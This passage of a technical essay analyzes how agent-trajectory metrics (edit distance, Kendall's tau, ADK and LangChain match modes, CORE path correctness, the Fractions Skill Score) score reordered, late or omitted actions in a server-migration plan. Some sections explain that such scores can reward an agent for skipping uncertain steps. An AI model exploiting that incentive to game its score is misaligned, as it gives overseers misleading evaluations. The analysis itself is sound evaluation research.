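The table also shows that tau gives the late notice and the early deletion the same score, since each reverses three pairs. *M^3-Bench* (2025) uses a more selective measure, which checks whether an agent has swapped calls that depend on each other. The database backup doesn't depend on the notice, so this kind of measure might not penalize the late notice. To catch the early deletion, it would need a record that the deletion depends on the switch.

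### What current software checks

Developers who test agents usually rely on existing software for these scores, and it mostly offers pass-or-fail comparisons. *Evaluation Criteria*, in the documentation for Google's agent-building toolkit ADK, describes exact, in-order and any-order match. Each comparison scores 1 or 0, and the final score is the average. Exact match is the default, and it gives all five variants 0.

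A pass-or-fail score can't punish a misplaced action twice, since a run can fail only once. It penalizes a misplaced action the same as a missing one, unless it uses any-order match, which doesn't penalize misplacement and so passes a run even if the misplaced action causes an outage.

ADK recommends exact match for a workflow that the agent must follow exactly and any-order match for cases such as five searches on one topic. This is good advice when the order of steps is either strict or flexible throughout a task. The server move mixes the two, because the notice can go out at any time before the switch but the deletion has to wait until after it. A developer who picks one mode for the whole plan will therefore score one of these two steps incorrectly.

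LangChain, whose open-source package agentevals compares trajectories, has four modes:

- *Strict* requires the same tool calls in the same order. The documentation suggests it for cases such as looking up a policy before authorizing an action.
- *Unordered* requires the same calls in any order.
- *Superset* requires all the expected calls and allows others.
- *Subset* allows only calls that appear in the reference plan, and doesn't require all of them.

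The subset mode catches unnecessary calls, which is its stated purpose. But it fails the agent that looks at a calendar and passes the agent that never sends the notice, so using it alone to measure correctness would rank the second agent above the first.

Strands Agents' *Trajectory Evaluator* has a language model make the comparison and gives it tools that compute exact, in-order and any-order match. Developers write the grading instructions. A sample set awards 1 for the correct sequence, 0.5 for the right tools in the wrong order, and 0 if steps are missing. The late notice now scores higher than the missing one, but the early deletion also gets 0.5.

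Evaluators can also list more than one correct plan. *AuditKIT* (2026) accepts several reference plans and scores each run against the one that fits it best. If the list included all five acceptable orders of the server move, the run with the late notice would match one exactly, and the run with the early deletion would match none. Choosing the plan after seeing the run inflates the scores, according to the documentation. Such lists also grow quickly when they must cover harmless lookups, so some evaluators use a dependency graph instead.

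### When leaving an action out scores better

The double penalty matters most when someone selects or trains agents by their score. The clearest case is a timetable with fixed slots, such as one for each hour of a working day. Leaving out an action leaves its slot empty and doesn't shift the other actions. An omitted action therefore counts as one error and an action in the wrong slot as two, so the agent faces the same choice as the forecaster deciding whether to name a square on the weather map. Including the action lowers the expected number of errors only if $p$, the chance of hitting the exact slot, is above one half.

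Suppose the notice goes through a slow mailing system. It arrives in the planned hour with probability 0.4, an hour later with probability 0.35, and two hours later with probability 0.25. Sending it has an expected penalty of 1.2, and not sending it has a penalty of 1. An agent that sends nothing therefore scores better on average, even though customers would be certain to get the notice within two hours of the planned time if it were sent.

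If the penalty is $m$ for omitting an action and $c$ for misplacing it, with $c$ greater than $m$, including the action raises the expected score only if the probability $p$ of placing it correctly is greater than $1 - m/c$. If the penalty for misplacement is no larger than the penalty for omission, the agent never gains by leaving the action out. Strands Agents' sample instructions meet this condition because the wrong order scores higher than a missing step.

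Edit distance leads to the same threshold of one half without any timetable, because a move costs 2 and an omission costs 1 at any point in the list. This is of practical interest because Elkoussy and Perez use edit distance in training. Their reward for a run at distance $d$ from the reference is $e^{-d}$. An otherwise perfect run earns 1 with the action in place, about 0.37 without it and about 0.14 with it in the wrong place. Including it pays if

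$$p + (1-p)e^{-2} > e^{-1}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{1}{1+e} \approx 0.27.$$

Other errors in the run multiply all three rewards by the same factor, so they don't change the threshold. The exponential weakens the incentive to leave actions out but doesn't remove it.

The incentive to skip steps is probably weak in practice here. The distance term makes up only a quarter of the reward. Half comes from a compliance score with separate rules for which tools the agent called, how often and in what order, so a model that drops a required call loses points there. The last quarter depends on getting the correct answer. If edit distance were the only reward, it would favor skipping a step whose correct position is uncertain.

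### Agents that operate a screen

Tests of agents that click and type often use a different method, *step accuracy*, which keeps errors from spreading. At each step of a recorded demonstration, evaluators show the agent the screen and the earlier demonstrated actions, then compare the action it proposes with the demonstrated one. They discard the agent's answer before moving on, so an agent that gets step 3 wrong still begins step 4 with the correct history.

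In the server move, an agent that plans to send the notice late would begin with the backup, which counts as an error. At step 2 the history shows that the notice has already gone out, so the agent makes the backup and is correct from then on, scoring 7 out of 8. An agent that would never have sent the notice also scores 7 out of 8, because the evaluators' history includes the notice for both agents. Step accuracy therefore penalizes a late action only once, but it gives the same score when the agent would have left the action out entirely.

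Early actions can cost more. An agent that wants to delete the old database as soon as the backup is verified will propose this at step 4. The evaluators put it back on the reference path, where the database still exists, so it proposes the deletion again at step 5 and at step 6. At step 7 it is finally right. One tendency to act early has caused three errors, as many as the number of steps by which the agent was early. (If the deletion was a momentary slip rather than a settled tendency, it costs only one.)

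*UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares such offline scores with live runs for agents using popular Chinese phone apps. The offline test had 545 steps from 109 tasks. Its step success is the step accuracy just described, and its task success requires every step of a task to match the demonstration. In the live test, agents could choose their own route, and GPT-4o judged whether they had completed the task.

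| | Offline step success (%) | Offline task success (%) | Live task success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UItron-72B | 84.1 | 47.4 | 54.1 |
| UItron-7B | 82.7 | 40.5 | 44.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4 | 29.3 | 38.9 |

Tasks here average five steps, enough to turn a step success rate of 84.1 percent into a task success rate of 47.4 percent. If errors were independent, the task success rate would be $0.841^5 \approx 42$ percent, close to the observed rate. All three agents did better live than offline. Zeng and colleagues explain that a live agent can go back and correct a mistake, whereas in the offline test one failed step fails the task.

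The live and offline scores are not fully comparable. The live test used only 86 of the tasks, because automatic login and other problems ruled out the rest. Zeng and colleagues also state that the version of UItron in the live tests had received more training than the one in the offline tests. Of the three agents, only UI-TARS-1.5-7B, from another developer, was the same in both. It gained 9.6 points, the largest difference in the table, so recovery from errors remains a plausible explanation. All the scores rank the three agents in the same order, but three agents are too few to show that the scores would generally agree.

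### Why matching a demonstration predicts success poorly

*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the gap between offline and live results mathematically. It starts from the premise that several actions may be correct on a given screen, while the demonstration contains only one. An action that matches the demonstration is correct, but a different action may be correct too. The paper calls a score based on this match partially verifiable.

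Let $M$ be the offline score, the average probability that the agent chooses the demonstrated action. Let $\eta$ be the average probability that it chooses a different action that is also valid. $H$ is the maximum number of steps, and $J$ is the probability that the agent completes the task when it runs live. They prove that

$$J \ge 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta).$$

$C$ measures how far the agent strays from the demonstrations. It is the largest ratio of how often the agent is in some state at a given step to how often that state occurs in the demonstrations overall.

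The expression in parentheses is the probability that a step is really wrong. An evaluator who sees only $M$ can't compute it, because $\eta$ is unknown. Two agents with the same offline score can differ widely if one makes real mistakes and the other prefers valid alternatives, like the agent that makes the backup before sending the notice.

The inequality is too loose to predict actual success rates. In a five-step task where no state recurs, each state makes up a fifth of the demonstration, so $C$ is at least 5. The bound then guarantees nothing unless $M + \eta$ is above 0.96. The proof also assumes that the demonstrations include every state the agent reaches. A displaced action breaks this assumption immediately. After the early backup, the backup exists but the notice has not gone out, and the demonstration contains no such state. The inequality does show that the gap between the offline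 score and live success depends on two unknowns, $\eta$ and $C$.

Yang and colleagues then saved versions of their models at various points in training and compared their offline step accuracy on AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks, with their live success on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks in a working environment. The correlation was 0.76 overall, 0.89 for models trained with a penalty for moving too far from their starting version, and 0.63 for models trained without it. For the models trained without the penalty, the rank correlation was only 0.53, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

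A correlation of 0.63 means the offline score accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in live success, while a correlation of 0.89 means it accounts for about 80 percent. The difference fits the theory, since the penalty limits both straying and the use of valid alternatives. But versions saved from the same training run resemble each other, so these figures probably overstate the evidence.

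Differences between unrelated agents can be larger. On the recorded tasks, GPT-4o with a separate module for locating buttons had a step accuracy of 57.0 percent, and the smallest GUI-Libra model had 57.3 percent. On the live tasks, GPT-4o with the module completed 42.6 percent and the GUI-Libra model completed 25.2 percent. Timing can't explain this whole gap, because agents also differ in how well they recover from errors. Errors in the reference labels also cause some of the mismatches. Yang and colleagues found errors in about 20 percent of the original AndroidControl labels and corrected them before running their tests.

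### Would checking the result be enough?

One could argue from these problems that evaluators should stop comparing lists and check only whether the agent completed the task. ADK has one criterion that judges only whether the agent reached the user's goal, and another for the route it took. Tang and colleagues describe a similar split, in which recorded tests measure component skills and live tests measure performance from start to finish.

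Testing the final state would handle many of these cases. It would pass the plans with the extra lookup and the late notice without comparing the positions of their actions. If it also checked the customers' inboxes, it would fail the plans with the missing notice and the wrong recipients. When evaluators can run the task safely and inspect everything that matters, a mismatch with one reference plan is no reason to reject a good result.

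But the early deletion also passes, because the service is running again by the end. Other faults leave no trace in the result. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of a medical agent that recommends the right treatment without making the required check for contraindications, the conditions that would make the treatment dangerous. Skipping that check could harm the next patient. They also describe two agents that give the same correct answer to a question about some computer code, one by searching the files and the other from memory. The second will give a wrong answer without warning as soon as the code differs from what it remembers.

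The results of outcome tests also depend on the judge. Yang and colleagues used two different models to judge success on a set of tasks on live websites. Their largest agent's success rate was 19.3 percent under one judge and 36.7 percent under the other. A program that inspects a database is more reliable, but someone has to write one for every task.

Finally, an outcome test requires the agent to act first, which is fine in a simulation. But a company that wants to approve the server move before it starts has to judge from the list of actions whether the deletion comes too early.

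## When a different order is still the same plan

An evaluator has to know which actions must wait for which others to see from a list that the deletion comes too early. A reference plan in a single order doesn't contain this information. In the server move, the list puts the notice before the backup and the switch before the deletion, but it doesn't show that only the second order matters.

### Leaving part of the order open

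Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that work out sequences of actions, have a notation for this. Bäckström (2011), in *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans*, describes a plan as a set of actions with a relation $\prec$, where $a \prec b$ means that $a$ must come before $b$. The relation is a *partial order*, which means that no action comes before itself, and if $a \prec b$ and $b \prec c$, then $a \prec c$. Unlike an ordinary list, a partial order can leave some pairs of actions unordered. Bäckström calls a partially ordered plan valid only if every list that respects $\prec$ solves the task.

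A dependency graph draws the relation as arrows. The server move needs seven:

- back up → verify → load → test → switch → delete → report
- notify → switch

The other constraints follow from these. Of the 28 pairs of actions, the graph orders 24. The four free pairs are the notice with the backup, the verification, the loading and the test. That gives the same five valid orders as before:

1. **notify**, back up, verify, load, test, switch, delete, report
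2. back up, **notify**, verify, load, test, switch, delete, report
3. back up, verify, **notify**, load, test, switch, delete, report
4. back up, verify, load, **notify**, test, switch, delete, report
5. back up, verify, load, test, **notify**, switch, delete, report

An evaluator who accepts only the reference plan (order 1) rejects four good plans, including variant 2, which is order 4. Variant 3, with the early deletion, isn't on the list.

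Kendall's tau gives these two variants the same score because each reverses three pairs of steps. In the graph, the three pairs reversed by the late notice can go in either order, but the three reversed by the early deletion can't, because the loading, the test and the switch must all come before the deletion.

Bäckström distinguishes two ways of changing the order of a plan. A *deordering* only removes constraints, while a *reordering* may also add new ones. His example is a factory that assembles toy cars, mounting the top at one workstation and the wheels at another. The original plan mounts the wheels first. Mounting the top first also works, and cuts the shortest possible assembly time from 25 units to 16 because the factory can inflate the tyres in the meantime. No deordering can produce this plan, because removing the constraint between the two mountings would also allow them to happen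 at once, and the chassis can only be in one place.

Both plans are good, but no single graph covers exactly these two, which is awkward for evaluators. A graph that left the two jobs unordered would also accept a list that sends the chassis to the wheel station, then to the other station, and schedules the wheel fitting only after that. Bäckström notes that his framework can't express that two groups of actions must not overlap. An evaluator can get around this by supplying two graphs.

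### Swapping neighbors

Mathematicians reach the same five orders by another route. Mazurkiewicz, in *Introduction to Trace Theory*, describes a theory from 1977 for systems in which several things happen at once, such as a database with many users. It begins with a list of which actions are *independent* of each other. Two sequences are equivalent if one can turn the first into the second by repeatedly swapping neighboring independent actions. A *trace*, in this theory, is the set of all sequences equivalent to a given one. (Many AI researchers use the same word for the record of an agent's run.)

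In Mazurkiewicz's example, $b$ and $c$ are independent, and $a$ depends on both. In $abbca$, the $c$ can move left past one $b$ and then the other, which gives $abcba$ and $acbba$. It can't move past either $a$, so the trace has three members.

In the server move, the notice is independent of the four actions that follow it. Three swaps turn the reference plan into variant 2, and a fourth gives the fifth valid order. The notice is then next to the switch and can't move any further. To produce variant 3, the deletion would first have to swap places with the switch, which isn't allowed. Kuske, who researches this theory, explains that the lists respecting a dependence graph always form exactly one trace, so it doesn't matter which description an evaluator uses.

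### Two arrows that somebody has to write

Deciding whether two actions are independent is harder. *Symbolic Partial-Order Execution for Testing Multi-Threaded Programs* (2020) gives a standard definition from software testing. Two actions *commute* in a given state if neither makes the other possible or impossible and both orders lead to the same state.

The notice and the backup commute, and so do the deletion and the loading. Once the agent has a verified backup, it can load the new server from that, whether or not the old database still exists, and both orders end with the same files in the same places. The deletion also commutes with the test and the switch. Variant 3 is therefore equivalent to the reference plan under this definition, which compares only the states before and after, while the outage happens in between. An evaluator could fix this by including minutes of downtime in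 the state.

Planning theory has the same gap. Islam, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning*, list three reasons why one action may have to precede another:

- It produces something that the later action needs, as the backup does for the verification.
- It needs something that the later action destroys. The backup needs the old database, so it must come before the deletion.
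- It would destroy something that the later action produces for a third. If the plan included wiping the new server, the wipe would have to come before the loading, or there would be nothing to test.

A program given only the technical requirements of each command would conclude only that the deletion has to follow the backup. The arrow from the switch to the deletion appears only if someone states that customers must be on the new server before the old database is deleted. A person also has to add the arrow from the notice to the switch, since the mail program works just as well after the switch. The dependency graph therefore separates variant 2 from variant 3 only because it includes what somebody knew about the customers.

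### A published score that accepts several orders

Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis (2025), in *CORE*, build the set of acceptable orders into a score. They describe each task as a *deterministic finite automaton*, a diagram of states in which each action leads from the current state to at most one next state. An action can do one of three things:

- It moves the automaton to a new state, which counts as progress.
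- It leaves the state as it was, like a harmless lookup or repeat.
- The diagram has no arrow for it in the current state. Michelakis and colleagues then record it as harmful and leave the state unchanged.

Before scoring, a step called *condensation* removes from the trajectory any actions that left the state unchanged. In variant 1 it removes the calendar lookup, so the plan matches the reference perfectly. Required checks can stay, because the automaton can have a separate state for "backup verified", and reaching it counts as progress even though nothing on the servers has changed.

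They then compare the condensed trajectory $x$ with each *golden path* $y$, a sequence with no harmful or redundant steps. With $d$ as the edit distance between the two and $|x|$ and $|y|$ as their lengths, *path correctness* is

$$PC = \max_y \left(1 - \frac{2d}{|x| + |y| + d}\right).$$

Suppose the annotator has supplied only the reference plan. The scores for the late notice, the missing notice and the wrong recipients are then

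$$1 - \frac{4}{18} \approx 0.778, \qquad 1 - \frac{2}{16} = 0.875, \qquad 1 - \frac{2}{17} \approx 0.882.$$

The only one of these agents that warned the customers gets the lowest score, because edit distance again penalizes a misplaced action twice. The agent that wrote to strangers outscores the one that wrote to nobody only because its list is one action longer and the formula divides by length.

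A second score adds Kendall's tau. For each golden path, Michelakis and colleagues take

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,PC + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

and again keep the best result. The table shows what both scores give when the annotator supplies one order and when the annotator supplies all five.

| | Path correctness, one order | Composite, one order | Path correctness, five orders | Composite, five orders |
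|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 1, extra lookup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variant 2, later notice | 0.778 | 0.835 | 1 | 1 |
| Variant 3, early deletion | 0.778 | 0.835 | 0.778 | 0.835 |
| Variant 4, no notice | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.875 | 0.938 |
| Variant 5, wrong recipients | 0.882 | 0.941 | 0.882 | 0.941 |

Using all five orders ranks the two harmless variants above the other three, but adding tau does not. With one order, adding tau slightly widens the gap between the late notice and the missing notice, from 0.097 to 0.102, because tau doesn't account for the missing action.

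The double penalty still applies to any action that falls just outside the valid orders. If the agent sends the notice immediately after the switch, the nearest valid order is two edits away, so path correctness is 0.778. That is lower than the 0.875 for sending no notice, even though customers would probably prefer a notice that comes a minute late to none at all.

The composite also gives odd scores on very short tasks. If the two lists share fewer than two actions, there is no pair whose order tau can measure, so Michelakis and colleagues set the order term to 0.5. A perfectly executed one-action task therefore gets 0.75. In one of their own examples, an agent skips the first of two steps. The formula gives 0.5, but they report 0.25, which is what a default of 0 would produce. This may matter for their results, because they attribute a low composite on messaging tasks partly to unstable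 order, and at least one of those tasks consists of sending a single message.

Michelakis and colleagues tested eight models in 14 simulated settings, such as a farm robot and a smart home, with about ten tasks in each. On legal compliance tasks, the agents reached the right final state every time but averaged only 0.41 for path correctness. The researchers attribute such gaps to skipped preconditions and wandering sequences of lookups. An incomplete set of golden paths would also lower the score, which is one reason it matters that they checked every task's automaton by hand.

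### Where independence breaks down

Whether two actions can be swapped often changes during a task, so a fixed list of independent actions can be wrong at some steps. For example, a deposit and a withdrawal on the same bank account can happen in either order if the account already holds plenty of money, but the deposit has to come first if the account is empty.

*Unfolding-based Partial Order Reduction* (2015), which presents a method for checking software, treats two actions as independent only if they commute in every state the program can reach. The deposit and the withdrawal therefore count as dependent if any run could empty the account. This caution is safe in software checking, where at worst the checker examines some orders it could have skipped. An evaluator who copies the rule will fail agents for harmless changes of order.

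*Reductions for Safety Proofs (Extended Version)* (2019) is more flexible, because it allows independence to depend on what has happened so far and a swap to be safe in only one direction. For instance, moving the deposit ahead of the withdrawal is always safe, but whether the reverse is safe depends on the balance. CORE's automata can also represent this, because an action can have an arrow from one state and none from another, but the annotator then needs a state for every balance that matters.

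Shared budgets cause a different problem. Suppose an agent has 100 dollars and wants to make three purchases of 40 dollars each. Any two fit within the budget, in either order, so an annotator who looks at pairs will call them independent. But the budget can't cover all three, so whichever purchase comes last fails. Kuske gives the general form of this case, three actions that claim two items, and points out that no relation between pairs can describe it. Rate limits, which cap how many requests a service accepts per minute, cause the same problem.

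A lookup can also go stale. An agent that checks the price of a flight on Monday and buys the ticket on Friday has followed the order the graph requires, but the price may have changed. A graph can forbid the agent's own actions from changing the price in between, but it can't prevent changes caused by other buyers or express a limit such as "within ten minutes". Bäckström treats deadlines as part of scheduling, which gives each action a time after planning has settled the order. Condensation can make the problem worse because, if only the first price check counts as progress, an agent that checks again just before buying gets the same condensed trajectory as one that relies on Monday's price.

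Finally, the annotator may not know about a dependency. For example, the backup program might clear a temporary folder that contains the mailing list for the notice. Variant 2 would then satisfy all seven arrows, but the notice would reach nobody.

Running the plan in a realistic simulation could expose this kind of mistake. *Prefix Executability* (2026) needs no reference order. At each step it checks whether the tool is available, the arguments are valid and the action's stated preconditions hold in the current state. It measures how far the agent gets before an action fails a check. This also covers bank balances and budgets, since the simulation tracks them. But the early deletion is an executable command, so it would pass unless someone had made the switch a precondition for it.

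### Listing orders or writing constraints

An evaluator who wants to accept several orders can list them all or write down the constraints. A list is easy to understand and can contain any set of orders, including the two toy-car plans that don't fit in one graph, but it can get very long. *Approximate Partial Order Reduction* (2016) describes a system in which three rooms each make one decision per round, in any order. Each round has six possible orders, so eight rounds have $6^8$, or about 1.7 million. If every decision in one round must precede every decision in the next, a graph of these constraints needs only 63 arrows. Nobody knows a fast way to count the valid orders for every graph, but checking one trajectory against the arrows is quick.

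*Cutscene Agent* (2026), a system that produces animated film scenes, uses constraints in this way. Its tests check every arrow against the agent's calls and separately measure what share of the essential operations the agent carried out. The separate measure is necessary because an agent that never sends the notice hasn't sent it too late either. (Gaia2, the smartphone test described earlier, also checks dependencies between actions.)

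Constraints can bring back the double penalty if the evaluator counts them carelessly. In tests of *SIGIL* (2026), a system that compiles skills for agents, GPT-5 checks a list of required behaviors, and breaking an ordering rule fails every behavior attached to it. An early deletion therefore fails two entries if the list has separate entries for the switch and the deletion, with the rule attached to both, but only one if the list has a single entry, "switch before deleting". The score also depends on how many arrows the annotator draws. The early deletion breaks one of the seven arrows in the server graph, but three of the 24 constraints those arrows imply.

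Writing the graph takes expert time. For *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), cloud architects wrote and checked the graphs for six cloud-computing tasks of 5 to 12 steps. A program can instead start from a valid list of steps and remove ordering constraints until no more can go. This is fast, but the result depends on which constraints it removes first. Bäckström proved that finding the fewest constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Islam and colleagues compared such programs on 3,345 plans and found that methods that treat groups of actions as blocks left more pairs of actions free to go in either order than even provably minimal orderings did.

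Another option is to build the graph from human demonstrations. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, merged several demonstrations of each task into one graph to avoid relying on a single path. Agents still did much worse on these recorded tasks than on live ones. Qwen3-VL-Plus, for example, completed 16 percent of the recorded tasks and 76 percent of the live ones. Zhan and colleagues suspect that part of the gap arises because every action must match an arrow in the graph, but the two sets contain different tasks and apps, so the size of that part is unknown.

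Li and colleagues infer the graph statistically from successful runs. Two actions that occur in both orders are probably free, meaning either can come first, but a consistent order may be a real constraint or just a habit, so the method needs varied runs. In artificial runs sampled from the true graphs, it scored 0.87 when 90 percent of the free pairs appeared in both orders, on a scale where 1 means that every arrow is right. At 80 percent, it scored 0.41. A simpler method, which draws an arrow wherever one order is more common, produced graphs that accepted 22 percent of the successful runs even when every free pair had appeared in both orders. Li and colleagues' method accepted 85 percent, so it would still have failed about one good run in seven.

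The server move shows another danger of learning from successful runs. If "successful" means only that the final state was correct, some of these runs will include an early deletion. The switch and the deletion will then appear in both orders, so the method may wrongly treat their order as free, and more data of this kind would reinforce the error.

Li and colleagues infer graphs in order to execute them. An unnecessary arrow only slows the work down, while a missing one can crash it, so they include an arrow when its estimated probability is at least one third. In evaluation, an unnecessary arrow fails agents that did nothing wrong, and training on such a score teaches them to copy the annotator's habits. A missing arrow lets a plan that causes an outage pass. It makes sense to include doubtful arrows for write actions that are hard to undo, and to have a person review the plans that violate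 them. For harmless lookups and messages, it is usually better to leave doubtful arrows out.

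## Giving credit for actions that are close in time

A dependency graph records that the notice must go out before the switch, but not how bad it is to send it a minute after the switch. Path correctness, the CORE score, ranked sending the notice a minute late below not sending it at all. Forecasters' neighborhood methods give partial credit to events that occur close to the right point, and they work in much the same way for time as for space.

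### The Fractions Skill Score

Roberts and Lean (2008) introduced the best-known neighborhood score, the Fractions Skill Score (FSS), in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events*. They wanted to find the scale at which a fine-grained rain forecast becomes useful, since a forecast that is poor for a single village may still be good for a whole river catchment.

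The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 4 mm of rain. On both the forecast map and the radar map, mark each grid square 1 if the rain exceeds the threshold and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Draw a window $n$ squares wide around each grid square, and work out what fraction of the squares in it are marked 1.
3. Compare the forecast fractions with the observed fractions.

Roberts and Lean illustrate this with a window of 5 by 5 squares. The radar shows rain in the central square and the forecast doesn't, so a point-by-point score would count a miss. But each map has six rainy squares in the window, so both fractions are 6/25 and the forecast is correct at that scale.

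Let $M_i$ be the forecast fraction around square $i$, and $O_i$ the observed fraction. The score is

$$\text{FSS}(n) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (M_i - O_i)^2}{\sum_i M_i^2 + \sum_i O_i^2}.$$

The denominator is the largest error these fractions could produce, which happens when no window contains both forecast and observed rain. The score is 0 in that case and 1 for a perfect forecast.

The score usually rises as the window gets wider. Once the windows cover the whole map, position no longer matters, and the score reaches 1 if the forecast and radar maps have the same number of rainy squares. A forecast with twice as many rainy squares as the radar map can't score above 0.8 at that width.

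Roberts and Lean plot the score against the window width and look for the smallest width at which the forecast is good enough, meaning that its score reaches $0.5 + f_o/2$, where $f_o$ is the share of the map on which rain fell. They tested models with grids of 12, 4 and 1 km on ten summer days. The 1 km model did best at scales above about 10 to 15 km. It reached the cut-off with windows of about 40 to 70 km, 10 to 20 km narrower than the 12 km model needed. Ten days is a small sample, but the result suggests that a fine grid can improve a forecast even when many of its storms are slightly out of place.

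### One late action

Forecasters have already extended the score to account for timing errors, and *Smoothing and Spatial Verification of Global Fields* (Skok and Kosovelj, 2024) lists several such versions. For a plan, a row of steps replaces the map, with a 1 at each step where a particular action occurs. This needs no threshold, because the action either occurs at a step or doesn't.

Suppose the agent takes an action $d$ steps later than in the reference plan, and the window is $n$ steps wide. To keep the count simple, imagine empty steps before and after the plan, and center windows on those steps too. Exactly $n$ windows contain the reference action, and each has a fraction of $1/n$. The same is true of the agent's action. If $d$ is less than $n$, then $n-d$ windows contain both, and there the fractions agree. That leaves $d$ windows with only the reference action and $d$ with only the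 agent's, so

$$\sum (M_i-O_i)^2 = \frac{2d}{n^2}, \qquad \sum M_i^2 + \sum O_i^2 = \frac{2n}{n^2} = \frac{2}{n},$$

and the score is

$$\text{FSS}(n) = 1 - \frac{2d/n^2}{2/n} = 1 - \frac{d}{n}.$$

If $d$ is $n$ or more, no window contains both actions and the score is 0. The notice in variant 2 is three steps late, which gives:

| Window width | Score for the notice |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.40 |
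| 7 | 0.57 |

The score reaches one half when the window is twice as wide as the displacement. In a plan of eight steps, $f_o$ is 1/8 for an action that occurs once, so Roberts and Lean's cut-off is about 0.56. The score for the notice is above this cut-off at a window width of 7 but not at 5.

It's doubtful whether passing this cut-off means much. Antonio and Aitchison (2023), in *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score*, show that its derivation mixes two reference forecasts. In one example, a rain forecast for East Africa reached the cut-off with windows about 2,000 km wide, although at that scale it tended to predict more rain where less fell. They recommend comparing a forecast with a random one, but still consider the old cut-off suitable for estimating how far a forecast misplaces a storm.

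The scores for the notice are also only slightly better than chance. An agent that put the notice in one of the eight places at random would average 0.375 at a width of 5 and 0.5 at a width of 7, compared with actual scores of 0.40 and 0.57.

### The whole server move

An evaluator can score a plan by averaging this score over every action in the reference plan. The table shows the averages for the five variants, again with empty steps at both ends.

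| | Width 1 | Width 3 | Width 5 | Width 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 1, extra lookup | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Variant 2, later notice | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Variant 3, early deletion | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Variant 4, no notice | 0 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Variant 5, wrong recipients | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A window one step wide gives the same results as position match. The worst fault of position match is that one extra lookup removes the whole score, and wider windows fix this. The late notice scores above the message to strangers at a width of 7 steps, and the extra lookup scores above it at 9.

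But variants 2 and 3 score the same at every window width, even though one is a harmless delay and the other causes an outage. In each, one action moves three places and three others move one place, and the score depends only on these distances.

Roberts and Lean also treat everything outside the map as dry, but they only use windows centered at points on the map. At a width of 5, this rule would give the late notice 0.50 and the early deletion 0.44. The scores differ only because the notice belongs at the very start of the list, where more of the windows are missing, so the difference isn't real progress.

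The score also depends on how an evaluator combines the actions. According to Antonio and Aitchison, forecasters usually add up the numerators and the denominators over all cases before dividing, partly because an event that is absent from both maps would otherwise give 0/0. Suppose an evaluator does this for eight actions on a timetable with fixed slots, where leaving one out doesn't move the rest. Omitting one action gives $1 - 1/15 \approx 0.933$. Taking it three slots late gives $1 - 3/(8n)$, where $n$ is the width of the window, or 0.925 at a width of 5 and 0.946 at a width of 7. The double penalty therefore returns, with a late action scoring lower than an omitted one, unless the window is nearly twice as wide as the delay. Averaging the actions' separate scores avoids this, because an omitted action gets 0 and a late one can't get less.

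### A charge for every step of delay

Edit distance adds 2 for any displaced action, however far it has moved. In *Metric-space analysis of spike trains*, Victor and Purpura developed a more gradual version for nerve signals. They wanted to know whether the exact timing of spikes, the brief pulses a neuron sends, carries information about what an animal sees or hears.

Their distance is the lowest total cost of turning one series of spikes into another. Inserting or deleting a spike costs 1, and shifting it costs $q$ per unit of time. Since one can always delete a spike and insert a new one, moving a single spike by a time $t$ costs

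$$\min(q\,t,\ 2).$$

Applied to a plan with $q = 0.25$ per step, the costs are:

| Steps late | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 |
| 8 or more | 2.00 |

The penalty for omitting an action is 1, the same as for taking it four steps late. If an action would be five or more steps late, the agent scores better by omitting it. In general, the two penalties are equal at a delay of $1/q$ steps. If $q$ is 0, only the number of actions affects the score. If $q$ is very large, every action that misses its exact time adds a penalty of 2, even if all the actions are in the right order.

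An evaluator who thinks that late is always better than never can choose $q$ so small that $1/q$ exceeds any possible delay. Victor and Purpura also mention a penalty of $1 - e^{-qt}$, which rises with the delay but never reaches 1. With the same $q$, the penalty is 0.53 for three steps and 0.86 for eight. This would suit the notice, but not the deletion, where too early is worse than never.

They also define a distance based on the gaps between spikes rather than their absolute times. This matters when an agent waits an hour before making the backup, because every later action is then an hour late. A distance based on absolute times penalizes each of those actions, while one based on gaps penalizes only the gap that was too long.

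### Late peaks in electricity use

In household electricity forecasting, the double penalty comes from errors in time rather than space. *A new error measure for forecasts of household-level, high resolution electrical energy consumption* (Haben, Ward and colleagues, 2014) explicitly borrows the problem from meteorology. Network operators want to charge batteries when demand is low and discharge them around the evening peak. A forecast that puts the peak slightly too late is still useful for this, but a flat forecast isn't.

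Haben and colleagues let evaluators rearrange the forecast before comparing it with actual use, as long as no value moves more than $w$ time slots. If $f$ is the forecast, $x$ the actual use and $P$ a permitted rearrangement, the adjusted error is

$$E^w = \min_P \lVert Pf - x \rVert_4.$$

The subscript means that they raise each difference to the fourth power, add the results and take the fourth root. This makes a missed peak count much more than several small errors. They demonstrate the measure on an artificial example with 20 time slots and one peak:

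| Forecast | No rearrangement | $w = 1$ | $w = 2$ | $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Peak at about the right time | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Peak somewhat off | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Peak far off | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

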